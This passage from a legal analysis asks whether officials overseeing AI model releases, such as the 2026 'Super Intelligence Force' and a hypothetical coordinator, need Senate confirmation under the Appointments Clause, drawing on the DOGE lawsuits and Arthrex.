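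Confirmation can also be slow, as it was for the first commissioners under the Act. President Truman appointed them in the autumn of 1946, while the Senate was in recess, and they took over from the Army on January 1, 1947. The Senate did not confirm them until April. The Constitution still allows recess appointments, but the Supreme Court held in *National Labor Relations Board v. Noel Canning* (2014) that a recess of less than ten days is normally too short for one. A President who took over an AI developer in an emergency therefore could not count on being able to make recess appointments.

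The 1946 Act is evidence of what one Congress thought sensible. Since no court reviewed these appointments under the modern test, the Act does not show that the Constitution required every part of the arrangement.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House already has an official whom newspapers call the AI czar. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced that Jay Clayton would lead a new Super Intelligence Force, whose name uses the President's preferred term for artificial intelligence. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Trump wrote that the Force would coordinate the government's "engagement" with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others.

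Clayton's federal office is Director of National Intelligence, the head of the country's intelligence agencies. "Czar" is an informal title, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). A Senate committee held a hearing on his nomination on July 15 (photograph in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), and the Senate confirmed him later that month (Khaleej Times). He was sworn in on August 3 (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

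The Senate did not confirm Clayton as head of the Force, and no such office existed for it to consider. The President created the Force by announcement after Clayton had already started work in intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that Representative Lori Trahan criticized the Force for lacking a strategy backed by congressional authorization.

The Force appears to have no legal power to decide anything about AI models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as an interagency body that coordinates policy. The Force has 120 days to write a report on risks, opportunities and the government's role. The report would be due at the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will go to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Hindustan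 Times. The Force is considering what powers the government might need, including whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force reportedly adopted its charter and asked the President's science advisers to study three kinds of risk, including the control of models. Clayton said the members had also set out a "protocol and path" to implement the White House accord with AI companies (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). But the accord is voluntary, so implementing it gives Clayton no power to stop a company's training run or release. This assessment depends partly on press reports, because the White House had not published details about the Force when the Hindustan Times described the charter.

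Leading the Force would therefore probably not count as a separate office under the Office of Legal Counsel's test, because the Force has a short-term task and no power to make decisions, however important its members are.

That would change if the President or Congress gave the Force the final decision on a federal laboratory's models. Clayton heads an agency and has been confirmed, so section 301 would let the President delegate a statutory power to him as Director of National Intelligence. Congress could also give his office the power directly. Clayton has called super intelligence "a national security issue", which would support treating the new duty as related to his existing duties. The link would be strong for a model that can break into computer systems, but weaker for a medical or educational model.

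The appointment problem would return if whoever led the Force held the power. David Sacks, the AI czar before Clayton, advised the President without holding a Senate-confirmed office. If Sacks had made final decisions on releases with only the President above him, his position would have matched that of the coordinator in arrangement D.

Having the Force decide as a group would not solve the problem either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the three vice chairs hold confirmed offices, but Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. A vote that included them would let people without the necessary appointments share the final decision. Even the confirmed members would need duties closely enough related to AI, which would be easier to show for the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering than for the head of the government's personnel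 office.

### The coordinator in arrangement D

The government could defend arrangement D by arguing that the coordinator only advises the President. It used this defense in lawsuits about Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by executive order in January 2025. The plaintiffs claimed that Musk had led the closure of an agency and canceled grants without Senate confirmation. According to an opinion column in the Butler Eagle, the government replied that the Appointments Clause did not apply to Musk because he held no formal legal authority.

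Judge Theodore Chuang of the federal district court in Maryland rejected that reply in the case about the US Agency for International Development. He thought it "would open the door to an end-run around the appointments clause." He found that no other official had ordered some of the actions. But the appeals court temporarily lifted his ruling, The Hill reported. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum wrote that "unconventional does not necessarily equal unconstitutional," though he acknowledged that the plaintiffs might find better evidence later.

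A second set of cases, in Washington, has lasted longer. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said in *State of New Mexico v. Musk* that the President may not create an agency by executive order and exempt its principal officer from the Constitution by calling him an adviser. In 2026 the same court let four nonprofit groups pursue their claim that Musk had used a principal officer's power without confirmation. Musk had left the government by then, so the claim continued against his successor.

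These rulings are weaker than a final judgment because the court had to assume that the groups' factual allegations were true. The court also dismissed two of their other claims and held that it could not review grants the government had already canceled, although it could still block unlawful policies on future cancellations. Someone who challenged the AI coordinator might likewise obtain an order that covers future releases but not past ones.

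Arrangement D would be easier to challenge than DOGE. In the DOGE cases, the parties disputed whether Musk gave orders or only made suggestions. The coordinator in arrangement D would plainly have the power to decide and would hold a continuing post. A court would therefore very probably find that he is an officer, and a principal one because he has no superior below the President.

A post the President created himself would have a second defect. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, argued in one of the DOGE cases that the Clause requires Congress first to establish an office by law, unless the Constitution itself provides for it, and the President then to fill it properly. A coordinator whose post existed only under an executive order would fail both requirements. If Congress created the post but told the President to fill it alone, only the method of appointment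 would be wrong.

The coordinator's title would not determine whether he is a principal officer. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Secretary of the Treasury created a Special Master to help enforce limits on executive pay at companies that had received government aid. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Special Master for Troubled Asset Relief Program Executive Compensation* that the Special Master was not a principal officer. He worked under a Secretary who had created the post and assigned its duties, whereas the AI coordinator has no such superior.

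Arrangement D is therefore invalid unless the Senate confirms the coordinator. This is still an inference, but it extends the cases less than the conclusions about arrangements A and B do. No confirmed officer can review the coordinator's decisions or dismiss him, so the conclusion does not depend on whether *Arthrex* applies outside adjudication or whether the power to dismiss is enough supervision.

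A court might cure the defect by refusing to enforce the rule that keeps the Secretary out of the decision, as the Supreme Court did with the rule on rehearings in *Arthrex*. The coordinator could then make recommendations, and the Secretary would decide whether to follow them. The President could tell the Secretary what he wanted and dismiss her if she refused, but a release would still need the approval of someone the Senate had confirmed.
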